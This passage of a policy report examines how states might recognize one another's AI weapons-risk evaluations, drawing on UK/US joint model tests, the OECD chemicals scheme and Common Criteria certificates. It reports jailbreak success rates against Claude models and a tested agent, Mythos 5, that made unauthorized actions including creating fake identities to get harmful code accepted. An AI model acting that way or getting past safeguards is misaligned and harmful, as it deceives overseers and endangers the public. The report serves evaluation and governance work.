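# Recognizing model findings, developer processes or national oversight systems for AI weapons risk

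## What a recognition agreement on AI weapons risk could cover

Under a recognition agreement, one state accepts another state's assessment work instead of repeating it. States have made such agreements about chemicals for more than forty years. The same idea could apply to AI models that might help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The ability a model adds, compared with a search engine and other available tools, is called weapons uplift. Some governments and developers now test the most capable models for it, often before release. Here, the home authority is the public body that makes or oversees the original assessment, and the relying authority is the body in another state that accepts it.

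No recognition agreement on AI weapons risk was publicly known by early December 2026. The public record contains only cooperation, joint testing and proposals, though intelligence partners could have an unpublished arrangement.

### Why two states might rely on one assessment

Few people can do this testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, puts Britain's AI Security Institute at over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its American counterpart at substantially less. A single study can occupy a large share of a country's specialists. To test one unreleased model at Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to take part and needed 67 experts to grade the results (*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 2026). Chemical regulators had the same problem. The Organisation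 for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, gave the scarcity of test facilities and specialist staff as a reason for its *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981).

The test material is also dangerous. Question sets on weapons can contain correct answers about how to make them, and a record of successful attacks on a model's defences shows others how to repeat them. Canada's AI Safety Institute, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that evaluators share such material only with vetted recipients who need it. Questions also need to stay secret because, if they leak into training data, a model may learn the answers and its score will then mean little. If one state does the testing and others rely on its results, fewer copies circulate, but the relying authorities may never see the questions.

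Developers have their own interest in recognition. They will not want to arrange access differently for each institute or wait through many rounds of testing that yield the same evidence, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). A state may also be unable to test a model before release. The Trump administration at one point asked American developers not to show unreleased models to the British institute, but has since dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A state in that position can test after release or rely on someone else's result.

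Some repetition is useful, though. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief on British and EU cooperation, lists mutual recognition of evaluation results as an idea worth pursuing. In the same table, it suggests that the two sides interpret results separately where the methods are uncertain, because disagreement between them is informative. That applies to weapons uplift, where the methods are still uncertain.

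### How testers measure weapons uplift

The simplest method is to ask the model a set of expert questions, such as how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong, and score its answers. The scores are easy to over-interpret. In the Canadian institute's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range to expect on similar questions) runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better. Once every new model scores near the top, testers can no longer use the questions to tell them apart.

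In red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and look for whatever dangerous help they can get from the model. They can prove that a capability exists, but Gupta and colleagues point out that they cannot show whether the model systematically improves what non-experts can do. To find that out, testers compare people who have the model with people who do not.

The Amazon study is one of the largest comparisons of this kind. Its 527 participants were non-experts, most with a little relevant training, and each wrote an attack plan for a fixed scenario. One group had ordinary internet search and no model, another had the model from the start, and a third planned with search on one day and revised the plan with the model on another. Experts who didn't know which participants had used the model then graded the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.

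The researchers counted a gain on any measure as material uplift only if it was statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for testing many measures at once, and was at least a tenth of the measure's scale (10 percentage points on a likelihood from 0 to 100%). They applied both criteria to plans that participants wrote from scratch with the model, and again to plans that participants revised with it. Only the radiological domain showed material uplift. In the chemical domain, the model helped people improve the operational side of an existing plan, but not the science.

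Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts' estimates of likelihood are informed guesses. Small studies can also miss real effects. Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier trial by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without a language model. The trial found no significant difference (p = 0.64), but 15 teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the models dated from the summer of 2023.

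### Capability and safeguards

The methods above can measure capability, meaning what a model can do when testers try hard to bring it out, which is called elicitation. A finding that a model cannot help is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it. Safeguard tests instead measure how hard it is for a user to get dangerous help past the trained refusals, filters and account checks. Testers try rephrasings, tricks and known "jailbreaks" on the model as the public would use it.

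World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a Chinese-led group of international experts, recommends that evaluators distinguish a model's inherent harmful capabilities from the risk that remains after safeguards. Amazon's response to the radiological result shows why. The company added adversarial examples to the model's training and updated its content filter, and on a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. A foreign authority that received only this second result would know that the model and filter together had passed, but not whether the model had lost the ability or the filter was blocking it. The difference matters if someone steals the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or the developer publishes them, because anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the filter. As long as the weights stay the same, a capability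 finding therefore applies more widely than a finding about safeguards, which holds for only one way of offering the model to users.

### The three things a state could recognize

An agreement could cover a finding about one model, a developer's process, or a partner state's whole oversight system. The table lists what the parties would share in each case.

| Object | Document that passes between states | What the relying authority accepts | What it stops doing |
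|---|---|---|---|
| Model finding | A test report on one model, in a stated version and configuration | The home authority's conclusion about the weapons risk of that model | Its own tests of that version |
| Developer process | A certificate or audit report on how a company tests models, decides on release and handles later changes | That releases under this process meet the agreed standard | Its own check of each release within the certificate's scope |
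| National oversight system | A formal determination, with a review of the partner's laws, authorities, technical staff and enforcement behind it | The partner's decisions about the developers it oversees | Its own review of those developers and their models |

A model finding concerns a model that already exists. If the relying authority recognizes a developer's process, it also accepts models the company has yet to build. If it recognizes a national oversight system, it accepts decisions about companies it may never have heard of. Broader recognition saves the authority more work, but the authority sees less of the evidence for any particular model.

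Even an agreement that covers only model findings needs good evaluation reports. The Canadian institute's minimum for a report is the purpose of the test, the method, the model version and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. Public reports often fall short. Gupta and colleagues cite a review by the makers of STREAM, a reporting standard, that found no model report that met its criteria for chemical and biological tests. An authority relying on another's findings would also need a confidential version of the report. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, proposes in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that detailed methods and threat scenarios go to trusted networks, which include government agencies. Specific vulnerabilities and private datasets would go only to those who need them for a decision,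 so the relying authority would have to argue that it does.

### Accepting data, accepting a verdict, judging a system equivalent

Recognition can also vary in strength. The OECD's chemicals scheme is an agreement to accept data. If a safety study done in one participating country follows the agreed test guidelines and laboratory rules, the other countries must accept it and cannot ask for a repeat. Each government still decides what the study means. OECD (2015) explains that a government may conclude that the chemical is too risky to sell, and may require further tests if it needs more information. A 2019 estimate put the savings to governments and industry at more than €309 million a year.

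Two states could accept every number in a weapons-testing study and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. In one study, the model crossed the threshold in one of four domains under Amazon's rule for material uplift. The researchers also recorded the share of plans in which experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level, with a threshold of 10%. By that criterion, the model crossed the threshold in all four domains, with shares from 19% in the biological domain to 69% in the chemical.

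An agreement to accept verdicts closes that gap, because the relying authority adopts the conclusion as well as the data. EU law anticipates such agreements for AI. *Recital 127*, in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, encourages the Commission to pursue agreements with other countries on conformity assessments, in which an approved body checks a product against the Act's requirements. Article 39 provides the legal route. Neither provision is specific to weapons risk, and the foreign body must apply the EU's requirements.

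Equivalence does not require that last condition. It is a judgement that different rules or methods give the same level of protection, so the relying authority has to compare the outcomes of two systems that may use different tests and thresholds. Howell and Ifayemi, in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a study for the non-profit Partnership on AI, observe that closely aligned institutions may be able to recognize each other's functions. They also warn that efforts to align rules for documenting models can settle on the lowest common denominator.

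In the chemicals scheme, a government accepts individual studies from another country because it trusts that country's system for overseeing laboratories. Each country inspects its own laboratories, and inspectors from other countries visit each national programme, normally every ten years. A non-OECD country that joins must accept the other participants' data from the start, but they need not accept its data until its programme has passed such a visit.

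### Updates, self-assessment and depth of scrutiny

The value of any of these arrangements depends on how it handles model updates, how much it relies on the developer's own assessment, and what happens when one state investigates more thoroughly than the other. The same three questions apply to the cases that follow.

An update is any change after the assessment to what the testers examined. It can take several forms:

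- new weights, through further training or fine-tuning on special data;
- changed safeguards, such as a looser filter, a new refusal policy or wider access for some customers;
- new tools, for example web search, the ability to run code, or a link to specialized scientific software;
- new surrounding software, including the standing instructions that a model receives and the programs that let it work through long tasks as an agent.

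Only the first of these alters the model itself, but any of them can change how much help a user gets. In the Amazon case, an update lowered the risk, and another could raise it again without a new version name. The developer is usually the first to know about an update. The World Internet Conference experts recommend a review of "major version updates", which leaves open who decides whether an update is major.

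Amazon was assessing its own model. Its staff and outside specialists from the firm Nemesys Insights devised the criteria, ran the study and reported that the repaired model had passed. Blind grading protects the scores against bias, but Amazon still helped choose the thresholds and scenarios. Self-assessment need not rule out recognition. Companies have always produced much of the evidence on their own chemicals. The OECD's laboratory rules were written after governments discovered fraudulent studies among the submissions, and they introduced inspections and traceable records while leaving companies responsible for the testing. An AI agreement would need to specify who or what would do the inspecting.

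An agreement could cover depth of scrutiny, meaning how much access, time and expertise an authority has, and whether it tests models independently or only reads documents. One institute may be able to fine-tune a model or look at its internal workings, while another sends questions through the same interface as any customer. A shallow test can show that a model gives dangerous help, but a shallow test that finds none may only mean that the testers did not push hard enough. A state with a strong institute therefore has least to gain from a weaker partner's reassurance, and a state with a weak institute may be unable to judge the reassurance it receives. The stronger institute may not fully explain its findings either. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the British and American institutes should withhold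 some categories of information from their counterparts.

### Where cooperation stops short of recognition

Recognition means that the relying authority stops doing some of the work itself. Exchanging methods or testing a model side by side, as British and American institutes have done since 2024, is cooperation rather than recognition, because each side can still repeat the work and reach its own conclusion.

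By that standard, the recent international texts all count as cooperation rather than recognition. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the first good-practice guidance from the ten-member network of government AI institutes, completed in July 2026. The guidance should make evaluations easier to compare, but it creates no duty to accept anyone's results. Britain and Canada used wording closer to recognition in October. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they promised to work on standards "to enable recognition" of appropriate security practices, but on evaluations they agreed only to explore coordination.

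The most recent multi-state text is Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which leaders of nine states and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on 9 November. The United States is not among the signatories. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with CBRN misuse as one focus, and to publishing their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. A relying authority could then read those findings, but the text does not require it to act on them or to refrain from testing the model again.

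In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. If such a body did the testing itself, states would have less need to recognize one another's results. The World Internet Conference experts prefer to exchange methods and run joint evaluations first, then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". Weapons risk may be a hard place to begin. Thurnherr and colleagues favour joint work where little is secret, but think Britain and the EU should work separately on evaluations that need sensitive information or deep access to a model.

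## British and American tests of individual AI models, 2024 to 2026

Joint testing by the British and American institutes is the closest governments have publicly come to recognizing a finding about a single AI model. Each institute began as an AI Safety Institute (AISI). The British one is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce.

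British and American cooperation on testing AI models is formally based on a 2024 memorandum. According to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the two governments promised to share information about the capabilities and risks of models and to build a common approach to testing. They also planned to explore staff exchanges and to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The announcement includes no promise by either government to accept the other's test results.

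In mid-2024 the British institute tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic, and shared its results with the American institute. There is no public evidence that the American institute dropped any of its own tests as a result. Later that year the two institutes began testing models together.

### Three joint assessments

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that October under the same name as its predecessor. A separate report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covers o1, which OpenAI released in December. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

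| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the institutes tested | A pre-release version, for a limited period | An early version without all the safeguards planned for release, for a limited period | The released model, in a hosting set-up that restricted the choice of tests |
| Domains | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, cyber, software and AI development | Cyber, with an observation on safeguards |
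| Comparison models | The earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview, GPT-4o | Both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview, GPT-4o | GLM-5.2 and leading American models |

Little of this testing bears directly on CBRN weapons, and none of it measures chemical, radiological or nuclear capability. In biology, only the American results are public, and they come from LAB-Bench, a published set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Claude scored well below human experts in three of the five categories tested, about the same on reading tables, and slightly higher on DNA and protein sequences. In the main test, o1 scored below the experts on everything except tables. The questions cover ordinary laboratory work, and the American institute left out knowledge specific to biological weapons. It remained uncertain how o1's scores might translate into real-world risk.

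The cyber results are more useful for judging recognition, because both institutes published them and used different tests. In each task, the model had to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text, and the task counted as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. The American institute used 40 public challenges. Claude solved 32.5% of them and o1 solved 45%, against 35% for the best comparison model in each case. The British institute used 47 tasks, 32 of them private. Claude solved 36% of the tasks at the level of a professional with one to three years' experience, against 29% for its best comparison model, while o1 solved 46%, the same as its best comparison model. On the easiest tasks, o1 solved 79%, against 90% for the best comparison model.

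The American test suggests that o1 is an advance in hacking ability, but the British test does not. Neither result is firm, because the samples are small (Claude's 36% comes from 14 tasks). But a state that had received only one result would not have known that the other differed.

The institutes agreed that Claude's safeguards could be bypassed. The American testers used variants of publicly known jailbreaks to get the model to comply with most harmful requests in every category they tried. The British testers found that a simple template raised the model's score on harmful multi-step tasks from 5.8% to 70.6%. Some requests in their tests concerned chemical and biological weapons, but the graders checked only whether the model complied, not whether its answers were correct.

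The institutes reported that the version of o1 they received made errors in calling tools and formatting its output, and that testers had to adapt their own software to compensate. The British institute concluded that it did not have enough time to assess the upper limit of o1's capabilities.

UK AISI and CAISI ran a selection of their cyber tests on Kimi K3. In one set of 41 tasks, a model must turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. GLM-5.2 had until then been the most capable open-weight model in this field, meaning a model whose weights anyone can download. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, which the leading models achieved on an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, K3 averaged 17 steps, GLM-5.2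 averaged 11 and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, and both institutes call all these results preliminary.

### Shared work and separate judgements

In 2024, neither institute gave a verdict that the other could have relied on. Both reports carry a disclaimer that the results do not indicate whether a model is safe or appropriate for release. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two helped each other with methods and interpretation. Their public summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, describes the tests as "separate but complementary". The British institute also had its own biology findings but chose not to publish them, so only the American results appeared.

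The Kimi K3 assessment is closer to recognition. The institutes published one set of results under both names, without saying which institute ran each test. If they divided the tests, each accepted the other's data for part of the conclusion, as countries do under the OECD's chemicals scheme. But this would apply only to a single model, and between two teams that know each other's methods well. Neither government is committed to accepting the next assessment, and neither has publicly based a decision on the other's part of this one.

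### How small differences of method change a result

In October and November 2024, the international network of government AI institutes held its first exercise to compare members' tests of the same model. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public question sets on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the three scores on school-level mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points, although all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step.

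The institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to the limit on how long the model could reason. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. An authority that relies on another's findings under a recognition agreement gives up this kind of check. If Singapore had tested alone and the others had accepted its result, nobody would have had a reason to look for the fault.

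A reading-comprehension test produced a wider gap, this time by design. The American team spent longer on its instructions and had the model reason before it answered, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. The model scored 82.7 for the United States, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. All three scores are valid measurements of the same model, taken with different amounts of elicitation. The model would have been above a threshold of 80 in the American test and below it in the other two.

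After a second exercise in February 2025, the network moved on to testing agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists participants from eight countries and the European Commission, but none from the United States.

One part of the exercise, led by Singapore, covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. In the language where each did best, one model behaved safely about 57% of the time and the other about 35%. Two other models graded the agents' behaviour, and people then checked the grades. These models disagreed with the human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient in most languages. An institute that relied on automated grading could therefore rate a model as safer than one that used human reviewers.

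In the cyber part, institutes from Britain, Australia and the EU first agreed on a common set-up and then varied one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes, and removing one tool or changing one prompt had no significant effect. But one model became less accurate as the testers increased the randomness of its output, while the other hardly changed. Faults in the test computers also affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed. UK AISI treats these as early lessons because the tests covered only two models and few variations. The results still suggest that an agreed method cannot fix every setting in advance, because the best setting depends on the model. The network has since written good-practice guidance, and it met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue that work.

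### What a finding has to disclose

These exercises show that an evaluation report needs more than the Canadian institute's minimum. An authority relying on the report would need to know how long the model could reason, how many attempts it had, which tools and instructions it received, and how the testers extracted and graded its answers. It would also want a list of the faults the testers found and corrected, since a correction changed Singapore's result by more than six points.

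The model that US AISI and UK AISI tested may not be identical to the one Anthropic released. The institutes give the exact identifier under which Anthropic's customers could use the upgraded Claude, but they also state that they tested a pre-deployment version and that an updated version might give different results. Their report gives two release dates, 10 October and 22 October.

A description of a test should also state whether the model's safeguards were on. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the institutes tested the American models with system-level safeguards off to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The public versions have those safeguards on, so a foreign official who didn't know about the difference might take the American scores as a measure of what an ordinary customer could get.

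For weapons tests, much of this detail stays secret because the logs are too dangerous to share freely. The network's members could exchange everything when they looked for the fault in the mathematics scores, because those questions were harmless and already public. Even the Claude report lists its attack methods only as "Known Attack #1" and so on, without the prompts, and the British institute keeps many of its cyber tasks private. A question that specialists wrote from classified knowledge can also reveal what a government knows about making a weapon.

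The published findings are therefore the ones furthest from weapons. US AISI and UK AISI note that the British biology results for o1 are unpublished "at this time" and give no reason. A relying authority would have to obtain such results through a confidential channel. It could also check the work without receiving the whole question set, by asking to watch the tests or by sending the home authority its own questions to run.

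### How a finding ages

The British institute tried three known types of jailbreak on two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released four months apart. The table gives the share of harmful requests each version complied with, and shows how much one update can change that share.

| Attack | Attempts allowed | June 2024 version | October 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known Attack #1 | 1 | 98.7% | 77.8% |
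| Known Attack #2 | 5 | 35.7% | 60.7% |
| Known Attack #3 | 20 | 53% | 19% |

The newer version was more resistant to two of the attacks and less resistant to the other. Part of the improvement against Known Attack #1 may be an artefact, since the institute had developed that attack against the June version. With five attempts, the attack still worked on 97.8% of requests. The product's name did not indicate that the model had changed. A state that had recognized the June result and applied it to the October version would have overestimated one weakness and underestimated another.

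Products built on the same weights can also have different safeguards. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model, but that Mythos lets vetted researchers do work that Fable blocks. A capability finding could therefore cover both products, but a finding that Fable's safeguards hold would not show what a Mythos user can obtain.

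Tools matter just as much. On LAB-Bench's questions about DNA and protein sequences, the upgraded Claude scored well below human experts without tools, but slightly above them with a programming environment and some standard biology software. On questions about molecular cloning, a standard laboratory technique, o1 with the same kind of tools scored below the experts when it answered once, but matched them when the testers took its most common answer over 20 tries. Any user willing to repeat a question 20 times can do the same. The weights stayed the same in both cases, so a finding of "below expert level" could have gone out of date without any action by the developer.

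A finding on weapons uplift can also become outdated as the tools that testers compare the model with improve. Andrew Strait of the British institute estimated in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems in cyber capability. If the gap is similar in biology, a model that gives large uplift when it is new may give little a year later. The model would be no less dangerous, but people could get the same help from an open model that nobody controls.

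Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, handles updates by tying each certificate to one product version. The institutes' disclaimers in effect tie each test result to one model version. Under that rule, frontier models need frequent retesting. For example, the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Mythos 5.1 was out by 1 September.

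#### Open-weight models

The problem is hardest for a model whose developer releases the weights, such as Kimi K3. The institutes published their assessment on 23 July 2026, and Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July. After release, anyone with enough computing power could train a copy further on attack techniques, remove what refusals it had, or run it in better agent software. A finding can identify one exact file of weights, but a single round of extra training produces a different file.

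A finding that the original model can do something dangerous remains useful after the weights are public, because an attacker can always run the original. A finding that it cannot do something is much weaker. K3 failed to run code of its choice in any of the 41 tasks, but that result applies only to the model as Moonshot supplied it, with the tools and time that the institutes allowed. Moonshot can correct the service it runs but cannot recall or repair the copies that others have downloaded, so no one can be held to the result for those copies. The assessment does not discuss modified copies. For open-weight models, a recognition agreement could cover at most the original file and an estimate of how much further training might add. To produce that estimate, the testers would have to do some of the training themselves.

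### Classified testing in the United States

In May 2026 the American institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the agreements, which provide for tests before and after release and support testing in classified environments. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and specialists from other parts of the government can take part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models.

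Such access allows deeper scrutiny than the short tests of 2024, particularly for CBRN risk, where the relevant knowledge is often secret, but it also makes the findings harder to share. A foreign government might receive only the conclusion, or evidence that only cleared staff may read. Britain is better placed than most countries to receive such material because it already exchanges intelligence with the United States. A wider group of states relying on the findings would not have that advantage.

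The test procedures are also not fully public. Fortune (2026) described a private American testing framework that reportedly includes a 30-day review, during which the government holds the model in a high-security environment and logs all access. In June, Gizmodo reported that it was unclear whether CAISI could still share its findings with the public. Publication did not stop altogether, since the assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, appeared the next month. An authority relying on these tests would need the same openness about American models.

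### The dispute over British access

Until 2026 the British institute usually did not have to rely on American findings, because American companies voluntarily gave it their models before release. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government testers models at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. According to Ticong, the testers' findings led the company to change its defences.

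In June 2026 the American government began to control who could use the newest models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, it imposed temporary export restrictions that cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted those on Fable 5 in July. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes as the first such request before a launch. The British institute could still test Mythos 5. In cyber tests with provider safeguards switched off, it recorded 19 unauthorized actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case an agent created fake identities to get harmful code accepted into a public software project.

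Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute. It was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The reason became clearer later that month, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior official said this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they’re American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to three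 models launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

By 11 October the administration had reversed its ban, according to the Telegraph. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and reports that the institute could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The reversal was known from press reports rather than a published agreement. Reuters, in an account carried by the Straits Times, reported that neither the companies nor the president's representatives had responded to requests for comment.

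### Dependence on the home state

The interruption lasted only weeks, but it shows how little protection British access has. The American government ended that access with a request, without a new law or court order, and the companies had no duty to Britain that they could cite in refusing. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organization, called any British strategy that relies on the AI institute for more than two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The quick reversal counts against the strongest form of that prediction, but British access again depends on the goodwill of the same administration.

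Testing after release is only a partial substitute for testing before it. The British institute could use a public model like any other customer, but safeguards would hide much of the capability it wanted to measure, and it would find problems only after launch. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. Even the assessment of a Chinese model depended on American cooperation, because the comparison used American models with their safeguards switched off.

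Recognizing American findings would look most attractive to Britain if it lost access to models, since those findings would then be the only evidence available before release. But Britain would also be least able to judge them then, because it would have no test of its own for comparison and the American authority would be part of the government that had denied it access. A British test revealed the unauthorized actions by Mythos 5, which an American finding might not have included. An agreement on model findings would therefore protect the relying state better if it also guaranteed that state some access, such as the right to repeat a sample of the tests before release on a version without safeguards.

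## Common Criteria: security certificates tied to one product version

Governments have accepted one another's findings about individual IT products for more than 25 years under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. Governments created it by unifying older American and European standards to make mutual recognition possible, according to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019). Intelligence and defence bodies from Australia, Canada and Norway were among the signatories of the original arrangement, Common Criteria (2000), which shows that even agencies with secrets of their own were willing to rely on foreign findings about commercial products.

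### From a developer's claims to a certificate

Blancco File Eraser 8.7.1, a program that deletes files beyond recovery, is one product certified under EUCC, the EU's version of Common Criteria. The IT security testing and certification company atsec issued the certificate and describes it in *Our First EUCC Certificate*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets out the rules, and the main steps are similar in other member countries.

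The developer begins by writing a security target, which describes the product, the threats it should withstand and the security functions meant to stop them. It also states what the evaluation does not cover. A developer can write its own claims or adopt a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product, such as passport chips.

A licensed laboratory, usually a private company, then checks the product against the security target. The developer supplies design documents and test records, and source code where necessary. The laboratory looks for weaknesses and reports to a certification body, which checks that the laboratory applied the methods correctly before issuing a certificate. In most CCRA countries the certification body has been a government agency, but the EU scheme also admits private certification bodies. EU rules require laboratories and certification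 bodies to operate independently of each other, although they may share a parent company. In *One year of EUCC*, atsec says its certification body will work with its laboratories in Sweden and Germany.

The certificate covers only version 8.7.1 of File Eraser. Under the current EU rules, the public report behind a certificate must list the version number of each component, the settings used in testing and the assumptions about installation. The developer must also ensure that any product it sells with reference to the certificate is "strictly identical" to the certified one.

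All EU member states recognize the result, according to the European Commission's *Cybersecurity certification framework*. Elsewhere, a CCRA member must accept a certificate only if the certifier is approved under the arrangement and the evaluation does not exceed an agreed ceiling. Acceptance means the member treats the product as evaluated, though it can still buy something else.

### Assurance levels and the 2014 ceiling

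Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. They indicate how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure the product is. Half of all active certificates are at EAL4 or above, and smart cards account for 32% of all certificates, according to *Chain of trust* (2024). Blancco's product is certified at EAL2, with an added requirement that the developer has procedures for correcting flaws.

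The 2000 arrangement obliged members to recognize certificates up to EAL4. A new version, ratified on 8 September 2014, lowered the general limit to EAL2, optionally with flaw correction. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a summary by Germany's federal IT security office (BSI), lists certificates based on a collaborative protection profile as the main alternative. International groups of governments, laboratories and companies write these profiles together, each for one type of product. Members continued to recognize certificates issued before the change.

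When the members announced their plans in 2012, they said they wanted evaluations to be comparable, reproducible and cost-effective, without long delays for commercial products. Evaluations at higher levels are difficult to compare. EAL4 specifies how much evidence a laboratory must examine, but much of the testing still depends on the evaluators' skill and judgement. A detailed profile leaves less to judgement because every laboratory works from the same requirements for that type of product.

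Some European states kept deeper recognition among themselves under a separate agreement, SOG-IS (2010). It has special rules for technical domains, which are groups of similar products that need the same specialized tests. A certifier had to earn deep recognition for a particular technology. When the agreement took effect, only the certifiers of Germany, France, Britain and the Netherlands had it for smart cards, according to BSI.

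| Arrangement | What members must recognize |
|---|---|
| CCRA, 2000 | Certificates up to EAL4 |
| CCRA, 2014 | Certificates up to EAL2, or based on a collaborative protection profile |
| SOG-IS, 2010 | Certificates up to EAL4, and higher levels in technical domains from certifiers approved for them |
| EUCC, since 2025 | Certificates at the EU levels "substantial" and "high", in all member states |

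Under these arrangements, states accept shallow findings from many partners but accept deep findings only from partners whose skill they have checked. A similar rule for AI could oblige many states to accept the results of basic tests of a model, while two or three institutes with proven expertise in biology accept each other's deeper work.

### The security exception and mutual checks

A CCRA member can refuse to recognize a certificate if doing so would conflict with its laws, particularly when choosing a product to protect classified information. This exception does little harm in a scheme that mostly covers commercial products. An agreement on AI weapons risk with the same exception could have almost no effect, since a state could describe nearly every finding as a matter of national security. Its drafters would have to define the exception much more narrowly.

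The arrangement also separates members that issue certificates from members that only accept them. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists Australia and Canada among the issuing members, while Cyprus joined in August 2025 as a member that only accepts certificates, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. A country without laboratories can therefore benefit from the scheme, but it has little expertise to question a foreign certificate. Before a new certifier can issue recognized certificates, experts from other members observe its work on an evaluation. Members also re-examine one another's certifiers periodically.

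The EU has written similar checks into law. A certifier that works at the "high" level must have a peer assessment at least every five years, normally on site. Assessors from other certifiers read its procedures, visit its laboratories and interview evaluators about specific attack methods. If the certifier does not correct serious faults in time, the group of national authorities that oversees the scheme can publish a negative opinion. These checks happen at least twice as often as the OECD's usual visits to chemical-testing programmes.

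As in the chemicals scheme, members accept a single finding because they trust the bodies responsible for it. An agreement limited to findings about individual AI models would probably also need some check on the institutes that produce those findings.

### What happens when the product changes

The members call their rules for changed products assurance continuity. They appear in CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the committee that develops the standard. If Blancco wanted a later version to keep the certified status of 8.7.1, the process under these rules would be:

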